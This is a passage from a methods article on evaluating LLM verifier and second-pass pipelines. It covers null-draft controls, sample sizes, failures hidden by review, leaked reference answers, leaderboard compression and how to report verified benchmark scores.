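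The strong verifiers probably didn't follow the placeholder's letter much, since their scaffold effects on GPQA were only −1.5 and +0.5. The weak verifiers had effects of −5.1 and −3.5, which are in the direction we would expect if they followed the letter, although neither is significant. An evaluator can check this without any more calls by comparing the verifier's answers where the letter happened to be right with those where it was wrong. Running the null draft once with each letter and averaging the scores is a better solution but takes more calls. Leaving the letter out would remove its influence, but the verifier would then see an unfinished answer, and real drafts are rarely unfinished.

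Another weakness is that the placeholder text makes clear that it does not address the question, which may lead the verifier to ignore it, whereas a real wrong draft sounds confident. A stricter control would use a confident but empty claim, such as "This option fits the details in the question best." The content effect would then measure what the generator's specific reasons and choice add beyond a confident tone. On short-answer questions, the closest equivalent of a random letter is probably a random answer of the right type, such as a year for a question that asks for one.

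### Why 198 questions cannot show a zero effect

Ning and colleagues describe the content effect on multiple choice as near zero when a stronger model verifies. Their data allow effects large enough to matter. The paired standard error gives these 95% intervals:

| Verifier | Benchmark | Content effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPQA | +4.5 | −0.2 to +9.3 |
| Gemini Flash | GPQA | −3.0 | −6.7 to +0.6 |
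| GPT-5-mini | HLE | +1.8 | −2.1 to +5.7 |
| Gemini Flash | HLE | −2.4 | −6.2 to +1.4 |

The two GPQA effects also differ by 7.6 points, a larger gap than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.01, treating the errors of the two pairs as independent). The comparison was unplanned, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to average the two effects and conclude that drafts make no difference.

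Ning and colleagues used McNemar's test with a continuity correction, which makes a "not significant" result slightly more likely. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found this version too cautious for small samples. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. It lowers the p-values for the GPQA content effects from 0.095 to 0.064 and from 0.18 to 0.12, so neither effect becomes significant.

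An evaluator needs an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible. Singh (2026) explains the procedure in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. The evaluator declares a margin in advance, for example 2 points either way, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% interval lies within it. Both GPQA intervals extend far outside ±2 points, so the study neither establishes a content effect on GPQA nor rules out a meaningful one.

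Random variation between runs is also a problem when the effects are this small. Ning and colleagues used the providers' default sampling settings. Because they reversed the roles, each model answered each benchmark twice with the same direct prompt, and the two scores differ by 0 to 1.6 points. Most of the scaffold effects for strong verifiers on multiple choice are no larger than that.

### Which runs support which claim

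Few evaluations need to answer every question that the four runs can answer. The generator's run is always available, because its answers are the drafts. The others depend on the claim:

| Claim | Scores to compare |
|---|---|
| The second pass raises the generator's score | F and G |
| The pipeline beats the better of its two models | F with both G and Q |
| The content of the drafts helps the verifier | F and N |
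| The review prompt helps without a real draft | N and Q |
| Review is the best use of two calls | F with a selector that chooses between the answers from G and Q |

The last comparison needs no more calls to the two models, since the selector can use their saved answers.

When the generator and verifier are the same model, G and Q are the same condition, so the evaluator can drop the question-only run. The re-solving effect is zero apart from noise, and the total gain is the scaffold effect plus the content effect. The null draft is still worth running because it helps to interpret self-review. In the control by Zhang and Shrestha, verifiers that saw their own answers kept over 90% of the correct ones. If a verifier keeps about as many with a null draft, its answers are stable whether or not it sees them. If it keeps far fewer, seeing its own draft makes it keep answers it would otherwise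 change.

Evaluators who review only the questions the model first got wrong are an exception, and they need to run the question-only condition again. G is zero by selection on those questions, but a fresh attempt would get some of them right by luck. In İşcan's (2026) *Falsification, Not Exposure*, three small code models retried 290 tasks on which eight earlier attempts had all failed. When given their failed program and facts from running it, they solved 26 tasks, 15 more than when given the same program and generic placeholder text (the null control). But they also solved 26 when they started afresh without seeing the failed program. The null control alone would have made the feedback look valuable, although discarding the program worked equally well in this sample.

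### Reusing saved drafts

The evaluator should generate the drafts once, save the complete responses, and reuse them in every later run. Otherwise F and G would come from different drafts, and chance differences between those drafts would look like an effect of the second pass. Ning and colleagues saved the generator's responses in this way but made a new call for every verifier run.

Their cache identifies each response by model, condition and prompt. The condition is easy to forget, but it matters when the same model both writes and verifies. The generator run and a repeat of it then have identical prompts, so a cache that ignored the condition would return the first run's answers for the repeat. The two runs would match perfectly, hiding all the variation between them.

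Running the verifier twice on the same drafts measures how much its score varies when the drafts don't change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If the verifier's two scores differ by 1.5 points, a content effect of 1.5 points from single runs could be noise.

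The evaluator should also apply the same answer extraction, and any format-only pass, to all four runs. A parser that extracts reviewed answers more reliably than direct ones would produce an apparent scaffold effect where none exists.

### How many questions a 2-point effect needs

The number of questions depends mainly on how often the two runs being compared disagree about whether an answer is right. With d for that share of changed outcomes and δ for the effect to detect, a paired test at the usual 0.05 threshold with an 80% chance of success needs about:

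n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ² = 7.85 × d / δ²

Showing that an effect lies within ±2 points takes slightly more questions, because the multiplier is 8.56 if the true effect is zero. Singh's tables use 6.18, which gives each side of the equivalence test an 80% chance of success but gives both together only about 60%. For a 2-point effect or margin, rounded to the nearest ten:

| Changed outcomes | Similar to | Questions to detect 2 points | Questions to show the effect is within ±2 |
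|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | – | 980 | 1,070 |
| 7% | Gemini Flash on GPQA | 1,370 | 1,500 |
| 12% | GPT-5-mini on GPQA | 2,350 | 2,570 |
| 17% | Either verifier on HLE | 3,340 | 3,640 |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, which is enough to detect a content effect of about 5 points at the 7% rate and 7 points at the 12% rate. Detecting a 2-point effect requires adding questions from other benchmarks.

Collecting more answers per question can partly make up for having too few questions. In a hypothetical example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that taking ten answers instead of one per question from each of two models lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

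A pilot of about 200 questions is enough for a rough estimate of d. If 12% of outcomes change in the pilot, the true rate is probably between 8% and 17%, so it is safer to plan for 17%. The pilot is too small to estimate the effect itself reliably. When Lin drew random sets of 200 questions from a 900-question video benchmark, 35.8% of the sets reversed the sign of a small effect measured on all 900.

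### What the runs cost

An ordinary two-model pipeline takes two calls per question, and the full design takes four. Each GPQA pair therefore takes 792 calls instead of 396. With 2,350 questions, the full design takes 9,400 calls, or 11,750 if the verifier reviews the real drafts a second time to measure noise. Running the null draft with all four letters adds three calls per question.

The controls add proportionally far fewer calls on a leaderboard where one verifier reviews answers from many generators. The question-only and null-draft runs do not involve the generator, so the evaluator needs to run them only once per verifier, provided that every generator uses the same answer template. For ten generators and 1,370 questions, the pipelines take 27,400 calls, and the two controls together add 2,740, or 10%.

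## Finding failures that the final score no longer shows

The four runs in the previous section divide up a gain in the score, but they don't show what the generator did badly before the verifier replaced its answer. An evaluation that saves only final answers loses this information. The evaluator therefore needs to save the generator's full response, the reason it stopped, and everything the verifier read. Six kinds of failure can then be found in the logs:

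| Failure | What the second pass does | Trace in the logs | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored format instructions | Puts the answer in the required form | The parser can read the final answer but not the candidate | Report the candidates' format failure rate |
| Truncated output | Finishes the work or solves the question again | The generator stopped at a token or round limit | Score finished and unfinished candidates separately |
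| Abstention | Supplies a guess | "Unknown" in the candidate, a definite answer in the rewrite | Compare the accuracy of these answers with chance |
| Failed retrieval | Answers from the verifier's memory | A right answer with no supporting passage in any prompt | Run the verifier without the passages |
| A worse new version of the generator | Repairs many of the new errors | More repairs than before, at a similar final score | Score both versions' saved candidates |
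| Wrong reasoning behind a right answer | Keeps the answer and writes new working | The same answer with a different argument | Have an expert read a sample of the candidates |

### Answers that never arrived

A scoring program can fail to distinguish format failures from truncation, because both leave it without a readable answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, separated the two for search agents, which answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The open-weight model Nemotron-3-Nano gave no readable answer in 118 of its 203 completed episodes. In 92 of these the final text was empty, and in 23 it contained an answer line in bold type, which the scorer's pattern did not accept.

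A better pattern would recover the 23 bold answers, but the empty answers need a better rule for when to stop searching. A verifier that supplied an answer in all 118 cases would hide both problems and probably raise the score.

Nemotron also returned empty answers when it had the evidence it needed. In 51 of the episodes, the software placed the decisive passage in the prompt at the start. In 19 of these, Nemotron still searched until its 20-round limit and returned nothing, even when asked for a final answer. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were right.

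The amount of truncation a second pass can hide depends on the token limit. Zhang and Shrestha allowed 4,096 tokens, and 5.0 to 7.4% of the solo mathematics answers reached that limit, with far fewer doing so in the other domains. Weaker verifiers were more likely to keep a right answer of their own when the generator's wrong draft was cut off at the limit (28%, compared with 19% for other wrong drafts). This suggests that a verifier relies less on an unfinished draft and re-solves the problem more often, so the final score may give little sign that the generator ran out of tokens.

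### Abstentions that become wrong answers

The same search study shows how an earlier answer can turn an abstention into a false statement. Pagadala and colleagues gave Gemma-4-31B passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer. On 383 questions, it sensibly said that it could not answer. They then repeated these questions with one of Gemma's own earlier wrong answers in the conversation, stated with confidence:

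| Response with the earlier wrong answer present | Questions |
|---|---|
| Still abstained | 190 |
| Gave the earlier wrong answer | 160 |
| Gave another wrong answer | 31 |
| Failed to respond properly | 2 |

None of the 191 new answers was right. A benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining would score these questions zero both times, although half of the abstentions had become wrong answers. The experiment had no separate verifier, but a verifier that reads a generator's confident guess is in much the same position.

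The wording of the request can also change how often a model abstains. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, gpt-oss-120b abstained 41 points more often on the same kind of passages. Even when the passages contained the answer, it lost 67 right answers with this wording, 34 of which became abstentions. A verifier prompt that asks for confirmation could therefore add abstentions, even though one that presents a draft as settled removes them.

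Some second passes require an answer after the model has abstained. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) includes a follow-up prompt for models that chose "Unknown" on a multiple-choice question, which removes that option and requires one of the other four. As the title suggests, some models may abstain on questions they could work out, so a forced answer isn't always a blind guess. The evaluator can check by scoring the forced answers separately. If only about 25% are right, they are no better than random guesses.

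Letting a model abstain in the second pass has the opposite drawback, because it can also abstain on questions it answers correctly. In *Not One Belief* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B was allowed to abstain after answering the same trivia questions twice. It abstained on 94% of the questions it got wrong both times, but also on 62% of those it got right both times.

When a verifier replaces correct abstentions with answers, the score falls only if the benchmark rewards abstention. Know2Guess, a benchmark by Meng and colleagues, has 1,080 test questions, 213 of which have no supported answer. Qwen3.5-9B correctly abstained on 197 of those. A verifier that always gave an answer would lose all 197, lowering the combined score by 18 points.

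### Retrieval failures covered by memory

A verifier that already knows the answer can return it even when the search found nothing useful. The score then appears to show that retrieval works. Pagadala and colleagues produced a similar effect by telling the agents the correct answer before they searched:

| Model | Right without the hint | Right with the hint | Opened an answer page without the hint | Opened an answer page with the hint |
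|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 13% | 34% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5 | 29% | 46% | 31% | 38% |

With the hint, Nemotron gained 21 points but opened an answer page only 3 points more often, so most of its gain seems to have come from the hint itself. Some may have come from better searching, because answer pages also appeared more often in the results, where the agent could read a 500-character preview. Applying this finding to a verifier's memory is an inference, but a hint and a verifier's memory both supply the answer without any help from the search.

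The most direct check is to give the verifier the question and the draft without the passages. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) uses a similar control with single models. It sorts right answers into those a model can give from memory, those that need the correct evidence in the prompt, and those it reaches only by searching in several steps. Only the last two groups are evidence that documents helped. The study also measures how often a model answers correctly from memory but wrongly after retrieval.

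An easier check uses the existing logs. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) reports accuracy separately for cases where the complete evidence reached the model and cases where it did not. If a pipeline is nearly as accurate without the complete evidence as with it, its score is a poor measure of retrieval.

To find these failures, the log must contain the exact text in the verifier's prompt, because a verifier can find a page without reading it. When Pagadala and colleagues put an answer page at the top of the first search results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46% of episodes.

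### Right answers resting on wrong reasoning

Even without a second pass, a score based on final answers cannot show whether the reasoning was sound. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students checked solutions that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models from early 2025, wrote for 146 competition problems. The models gave the right answer to 117 problems (80.1%), but the reasoning was sound for only 58 (39.7%). On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 of 31 answers were right, but none had sound reasoning. Common faults included testing a few examples and assuming the pattern continued.

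A verifier that rewrites solutions makes correct guesses harder to find. Its instructions often require a complete solution, so it may keep the right answer and replace the guess with a proper argument. The transition table then records a right answer that stayed right, and anyone who reads the final solution will think the generator reasoned well. This is an inference rather than a measured result, since Guo and colleagues studied single-pass solutions. Evaluators can check for this by reading the generator's own working on a sample of questions where both answers were right.

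### How one verifier compresses a leaderboard

When the same verifier reviews every generator, it also shrinks the differences between them. With A for the generator's accuracy, R for the recovery rate and H for the harm rate, the score after review is:

final score = A(1 − H) + (1 − A)R = R + A(1 − H − R)

If R and H are the same for every generator, review multiplies the gap between any two of them by 1 − H − R. With R = 50% and H = 5%, that factor is 0.45. Two generators that score 60% and 80% without review score 77% and 86% with it, so a 20-point gap becomes 9 points. Any generator would score between 50% and 95% after review.

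If the verifier ignores the drafts, its recovery rate equals its own accuracy and its harm rate equals its own error rate, so the factor is zero. The factor can also be negative. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for errors, R was 62.3% and H was 45.4%, for a factor of −0.08. A shared verifier with those rates would reverse the generators' ranking, although the differences between their final scores would be tiny.

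The GPT-4o filter described earlier removed about three quarters of the gap between two Gemma models without rewriting anything. In Zhang and Shrestha's thinking experiment, a verifier that does rewrite answers removed nearly the whole gap between two other models. Without extended thinking, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.9% and Qwen3-32B scored 85.1% on the full set of 2,500 mathematics problems, a difference of about 44 points. After Qwen3-8B reviewed their answers to 500 of these problems with thinking on, the scores were 93.6% and 93.4%.

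Compression can also hide a regression, where a new version of a model is worse than the old one. In a hypothetical case calculated from the formula with the rates above, a generator's score falls from 80% to 76% before review, but only from 86.0% to 84.2% after it. Detecting a drop of 1.8 points takes about five times as many questions as detecting a drop of 4 points, if the share of questions whose outcome changes between versions is the same in both cases.

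Comparing the draft answers saved from each version can reveal failures that the final score hides. If the same model generates and verifies the answers, an upgrade changes both steps at once, and a better verifier may conceal a worse generator. In that case, the evaluator should also run the old drafts through the new verifier and the new drafts through the old one.

### When unequal rates reverse the ranking

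A verifier's error rates vary with the model that generated the answers. Zhou and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-72B accepts wrong mathematics answers (its false positive rate). At the rates they found, a verifier that rewrites only the answers it rejects could repair at most 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and 17% of Qwen3-32B's.

Suppose two generators score 60% and 80% alone, and a verifier has these two recovery rates and breaks 5% of right answers from either. The weaker generator ends ahead, by 84.2% to 79.4%:

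- 0.95 × 60 + 0.68 × 40 = 84.2
- 0.95 × 80 + 0.17 × 20 = 79.4

This assumes that the verifier corrects every mistake it detects. If it corrects only half of them, the scores are 70.6% and 77.7%, and the order stays the same. Even then, a weaker generator that scored at least 72% without the verifier would overtake the one that scored 80%.

Verification reverses the ranking of two generators when the weaker one's net gain exceeds the stronger one's by more than the original gap between their scores. This is most likely when the original scores are close, when the stronger generator's mistakes are harder to detect, or when the stronger generator resembles the verifier and self-agreement bias lowers its recovery rate.

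The 29-model study contains a reversal of this kind, although each model reviewed its own answers. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-70B led Llama-3.1-8B by 35.5% to 17.4% before review, but the smaller model led by 43.0% to 36.1% afterwards. The study's own protocol checks are a good reason to be cautious about this result.

### Protocol checks in the 29-model study

For some models on GSM8K, Zhang used a verifier prompt that made the first answer the default. The model had to reply with KEEP and the old answer, or with CHANGE and a new one. A program then applied the decision, so the score depends on the program as well as the model.

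OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers out of 1,319 both before and after review, with no repairs or breaks recorded. The model explicitly chose KEEP 869 times, and the program kept the first answer by default another 432 times. The harm rate of zero therefore partly reflects the program's default, which decided about a third of the cases, rather than the model's judgement.

For three other models, Zhang scored the second pass in two ways. One score follows the KEEP or CHANGE rule, and the other uses whatever answer the program extracted from the second response:

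| Model | First answer | Score under the rule | Score of the extracted answer | KEEP | CHANGE | Failed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 43.0% | 44.8% | 568 | 731 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9% | 37.1% | 0.0% | 586 | 69 | 664 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 47.5% | 48.6% | 26.8% | 1,225 | 26 | 68 |

Review lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score from 37.9% to either 37.1% or zero, depending on which answer counted. The zero can't be a fair measure of the model's judgement, because repeating its first answers would have scored 37.9%. It almost certainly comes from the output format or the extraction, and the 664 failed changes, half of all the responses, support this explanation. An evaluator who saw only the 37.1% would not know that half of the reviews had failed.

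The study let Phi-4-reasoning-plus write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, then used a short prompt to get its answer. The model reached that limit on 650 of its first attempts and 546 of its reviews. The study records 27 repairs and 31 breaks, but many of them compare answers drawn from unfinished reasoning, so the counts could be quite different with a higher limit.

There is some evidence that limiting reply length changes the results of revision experiments. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) trained a classifier to predict which of a model's wrong answers it would correct after pushback, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Qwen3-4B's replies were limited to 96 tokens, the classifier scored 0.59 to 0.67, so correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones seemed to share a cause. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it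 scored 0.41 to 0.49, which no longer showed a connection between the two.

Knowing the model and benchmark may not be enough to identify a result. For Llama-3.1-70B on GSM8K, the study's main table shows a rise from 35.5% to 36.1%, while a separate diagnostic plot shows a fall from about 35.5% to 8.3%. Zhang warns that the plot comes from a different summary and that its connection to the main result is unknown.

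### What a first score of 17.4% suggests

Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K from the suspiciously low score of 17.4% noted earlier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 68.9% for Meta's 8B model even on MGSM, which has similar problems in several languages.

Two other studies tested GSM8K with and without chain of thought, in which the model writes out its working before it answers. They are *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). Their results for three of Zhang's models support the explanation that the first pass left little room for reasoning:

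| Model | First answer in Zhang's study | Direct answer elsewhere | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% | 20.1% and 9% | 86.4% and 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35.5% | 39.1% | 96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7% | 20% | 90% |

All three first scores seem to come from direct answers with no working. Unreadable output is a less likely cause, because all but 0.5% of the 8B model's direct answers in the 2024 study were readable, and the model still scored only 20.1%. The benchmark wasn't too hard for the study's set-up either, since Phi-4-reasoning, which wrote out its reasoning first, scored 95.5%.

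If the first pass gave Llama-3.1-8B no room to write out its working, the 381 "recovered" answers probably include many that it would have got right at first with an ordinary prompt. Answering directly a second time would probably have left its score near 20%, so the rise to 43.0% suggests that it wrote some working during the review, even though the verifier prompt for arithmetic asked only for the decision and the answer. Zhang's tables can't confirm this, but the saved responses could. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B started from similarly low scores and barely changed, so a low baseline alone doesn't produce the gain.

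Either way, the reviewed score of 43.0% is only about half the model's score in a single call with chain of thought. The 25.5-point difference between the two recorded passes is real, but it is poor evidence that the model can find its own mistakes.

The rates are also a misleading forecast for a properly prompted model. Llama-3.1-8B's recovery and harm rates in this study imply a break-even accuracy of about 65%. At a starting score of 85%, the same rates would lower its accuracy by 11 points. A better first prompt would probably change the rates, but the reported gain is no reason to expect a benefit. The reversed ranking of the 8B and 70B models has the same weakness, because neither started from its normal score.

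An evaluator can catch this problem by comparing the generator's solo score with published results for the same model, benchmark and prompt style. If the solo score is much lower, the evaluator should find out why before interpreting the recovery rate.

### A verifier that has seen the answers

The most serious failure is leaking the reference answer to the verifier. This could happen if the software puts the whole question record in the prompt, including its answer field, or if a search returns a copy of the benchmark. The software can also leak the answer indirectly, as in the earlier experiments that used the reference answer to decide when to stop the review.

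In *Not One Belief*, Qwen2.5-7B answered 81 trivia questions wrongly and was still wrong when asked again. Further requests had corrected only three of these answers by the tenth turn, and a fresh conversation corrected none. A message containing the reference answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on its wording. When the message was written as a retrieved note, it changed only 4 of 114 right answers to wrong ones.

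A leak therefore makes a verifier look excellent, with a high recovery rate and a low harm rate. The best place to look for a leak is in the questions that neither model can answer alone. In the main experiments by Zhang and Shrestha, stronger verifiers got only about 9% of those questions right after review. The rate will vary with the task, but a verifier that solves most of them needs an explanation.

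Searching the final answers for the exact reference text will miss some leaks. When the message used another accepted form of the answer, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 77% of its errors but copied that form only 49% of the time. Searching the complete verifier prompts, including retrieved passages, is safer. Another simple test is to replace the reference answers in the data file with distinctive false ones and rerun a few questions. If the false answers appear in the output, the verifier has access to the file's answers.

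Memorisation is harder to rule out. A verifier adds another way for a public test to leak, since the benchmark may have been in the verifier's training data even if it wasn't in the generator's. The four-run design of Ning and colleagues doesn't help much, because a memorised answer raises the verifier's question-only score. The design counts that as re-solving and can't distinguish memory from ability.

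Labels for contamination risk are also weak evidence. Meng and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on questions they labeled as having a high or low risk of appearing in training data. The model scored 8.6 points higher on the high-risk questions when they matched the groups by subject, but 10.2 points lower when they matched them by the benchmark's question categories.

A better test uses new questions written after both models' training ended and about as hard as the old ones. The generator and the verifier should each answer both sets alone. If only the verifier does much worse on the new questions, its memory of the old ones is a likely source of the pipeline's gain.

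## Reporting a verified score and checking someone else's

Most of the checks so far need the saved answers, but a reader of a published result usually has only the score. Nine items in a report would let that reader reconstruct what the verifier did. An evaluator who kept the logs already has eight of them. The ninth is the verifier's score when it answers the questions alone, which takes one more model call per question.

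| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Scores before and after the second pass, with the same extraction | Their difference is the verifier's net effect |
| Both models, with exact versions and dates of use | A provider can change the model behind a name, so a later rerun may test something else |
| The full verifier prompt | Wording alone can turn a gain into a loss |
| Everything the verifier could see | Search results or fuller instructions may explain the gain, and a leaked reference answer makes it worthless |
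| Fallback rules | Returning the draft after an unreadable reply hides a failure that another rule would score as zero |
| Transition counts | A net gain of 10 answers could be 10 repairs, or 150 repairs and 140 breaks |
| The verifier's score alone | If it matches the pipeline's score, the drafts may have added nothing |
| Calls and tokens per question | Extra attempts can raise a score without any checking |
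| Per-question records | Readers can calculate paired error bars and try another parser |

Existing reporting standards cover parts of this list. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires a brief description of resource limits and any scaffolding, meaning the software around the model. *EvalCards* (2025) recommends separating plain results from those that used other prompting strategies, and making the prompts available. The GUIDE-LLM checklist has an item for post-processing, which *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) completes with a parsing rule, a method of combining answers and a rule for ties. A second pass could be reported under scaffolding or post-processing, but a one-line description would not show how many answers the pass changed.

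Papers often omit cost. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that the papers it audited did worst on cost reporting. It also notes that papers often report SWE-bench results from their own scaffolds without comparing those scaffolds with the benchmark's original one.

Huang and Deng report nearly everything on the list for CounterRefine. For the Claude run on SimpleQA, they give the share of answers in each of the four before-and-after groups. The verifier never returned an unreadable reply. The share of questions without an attempted answer stayed at 1.2%, so forced guesses can't explain much of the gain. They also give the number of extra model calls and searches per question. The paper doesn't include the full prompts, the answers to each question, or a SimpleQA score for the same model given all the evidence but no draft.

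### Claude 4 and its scoring model

The Claude 4 announcement is a mixed case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gives two scores for each model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems:

| Model | Standard score | "High compute" score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |

For the second column, Anthropic sampled several attempts at each problem and discarded those that broke the software project's visible tests. An internal scoring model then chose one of the remaining attempts without rewriting it, so it is a selector. According to the fine print quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, the company also used a scoring model for extra results on GPQA, AIME and Terminal-Bench.

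Publishing both scores is good practice because a reader can use the standard score and ignore the other. The appendix also states that the selection used no hidden test information. But it doesn't state the number of attempts, which scoring model was used or how much computation was used, so nobody outside the company can repeat the result or judge whether 7 points were worth the computation.

The two scores are also not enough to separate the scoring model's contribution from that of the visible tests. That requires a third number, the accuracy of a random choice among the attempts that passed those tests. The scoring model's contribution is the final score minus this accuracy.

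### One model with two ARC-AGI-3 scores

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model has two sets of scores on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. The standard software lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Neither is a second verification pass, but the case shows how much a component outside the model can change its score. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

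| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Reporting is about as clear as it can be when it gives a score and a cost for every setting. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize also publishes replays of the model's run on each task. For its first two test sets, it releases the outputs, durations, costs and individual task scores.

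The model's developer presented the result less carefully. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 99.9% in its opening paragraphs and mentions the different software only in a footnote. Its results table puts that score beside 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard software, and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without mentioning this.

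A fairer comparison was possible, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of the same two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol less than two months before Astra's results. On the standard software, Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is still very large, at 62.7% to 7.8%.

A leaderboard can prevent much of this confusion by including the software in each entry's name. Snorkel AI does this for MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 financial modelling tasks. "Astra (Codex)" passes 16 tasks (15.8%), and "Astra (ChatGPT)" passes 8 (7.9%).

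### Scores that include a second model's answers

Safety filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable models block some prompts, mostly about biology and cybersecurity, and an evaluator can have an older Claude model answer those instead. Evaluators had to decide how to treat these answers. The fallback model doesn't check the first model's work as a verifier would, but when it is used, it is also unclear whose ability the score measures.

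Artificial Analysis (2026) published a blended score of 64.9 for Fable 5 on its index of ten tests and disclosed that the fallback model had been used on about 8% of tasks. Vals AI gave more detail by also calculating scores that count every task with fallback help as a failure. The GPQA figures below come from *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, and the others from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026):

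| Model | Benchmark | Fallback answers count | Fallback tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |
| Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1 | Vals Index (several benchmarks combined) | 67.87% | 66.85% |

The score on SRE Bench fell by more than half, but the combined index moved by only one point. Reporting only an average across benchmarks can therefore hide a large contribution from a second model.

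Vals AI also reports that 195 of the 262 SRE Bench tasks involved the fallback. The percentages correspond to 60 solved tasks, 28 of them without the fallback, so the other 32 were among the 195 that involved it. A report on a verifier should let readers work out this kind of breakdown.

The lower score doesn't measure the first model alone either, because every task on which the filter intervened counts as a failure, even if the model could have solved it. A comparison without filters is better evidence. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's system cards, Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Fable 5 with its fallback scored 84.3%.

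Even identifying the second model's answers can be difficult. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded each switch between models in a separate log event, not in the answer, so an evaluator who saved only the answers could not have told which model wrote each one.

### Publishing the best of several prompts

A fully documented score can still be too high if the evaluator chose the verifier prompt by its score on the test questions. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts and publishes the best result. Even if all ten are equally good, the published score will be inflated by luck on those questions, an effect known as the winner's curse.

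A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let d be the share of questions on which two prompts differ in whether the final answer is right, and n the number of questions. If the prompts are equally good and their luck is independent, the best of ten will on average exceed their true accuracy by:

expected inflation = 1.54 × √(d / 2n)

With 500 questions and d = 10%, this is about 1.5 points. The multiplier is 1.16 for five prompts and 1.87 for twenty. The generator's score doesn't depend on the verifier prompt, so all the inflation goes into the reported gain. If one prompt is much better than the rest, it would win without luck, so the inflation is close to zero.

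Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied the same problem on leaderboards, where the choice is among competing systems. They estimate that the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2% among 173 entries, was 0.9 points too high. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate that the top score was inflated by between 0.09 and 3.86 points.

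They checked their method by ranking the systems on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The top-ranked system's first score was off by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced the error to 0.73. Applying these results to verifier prompts is an inference. Different prompts for one model probably produce the same result on more questions than different systems do, which would make the inflation smaller.

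The usual remedy is a held-out set. The evaluator divides the questions before trying any prompt, chooses the prompt on one part, runs it once on the other, and publishes that score with the number of prompts tried. If the evaluator changes the prompt after seeing a disappointing score, the second part is no longer held out. When questions are scarce, the evaluator can choose a prompt on each half, score it on the other half, and average the two scores. The average measures how well the selection procedure works, since a different prompt may do best on each half.

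ARC Prize similarly uses hidden tasks, accepting an outside team's score only if the results on public and hidden tasks are within 3 points of each other on its second test set, or within 15 on its third. A 15-point limit would catch a system built around the public tasks, but not a prompt that beat others by 2 points through luck.

Choosing other settings by their test scores has the same effect. OpenAI states that its scores for Astra are "the maximum at any effort". With the Provider Adapter, five of the six effort levels scored between 98.0% and 99.9%, so the top level may have come first by chance. With the standard software, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so chance probably had little effect on which level came first. Readers can judge this only because ARC Prize published the scores for all the levels.

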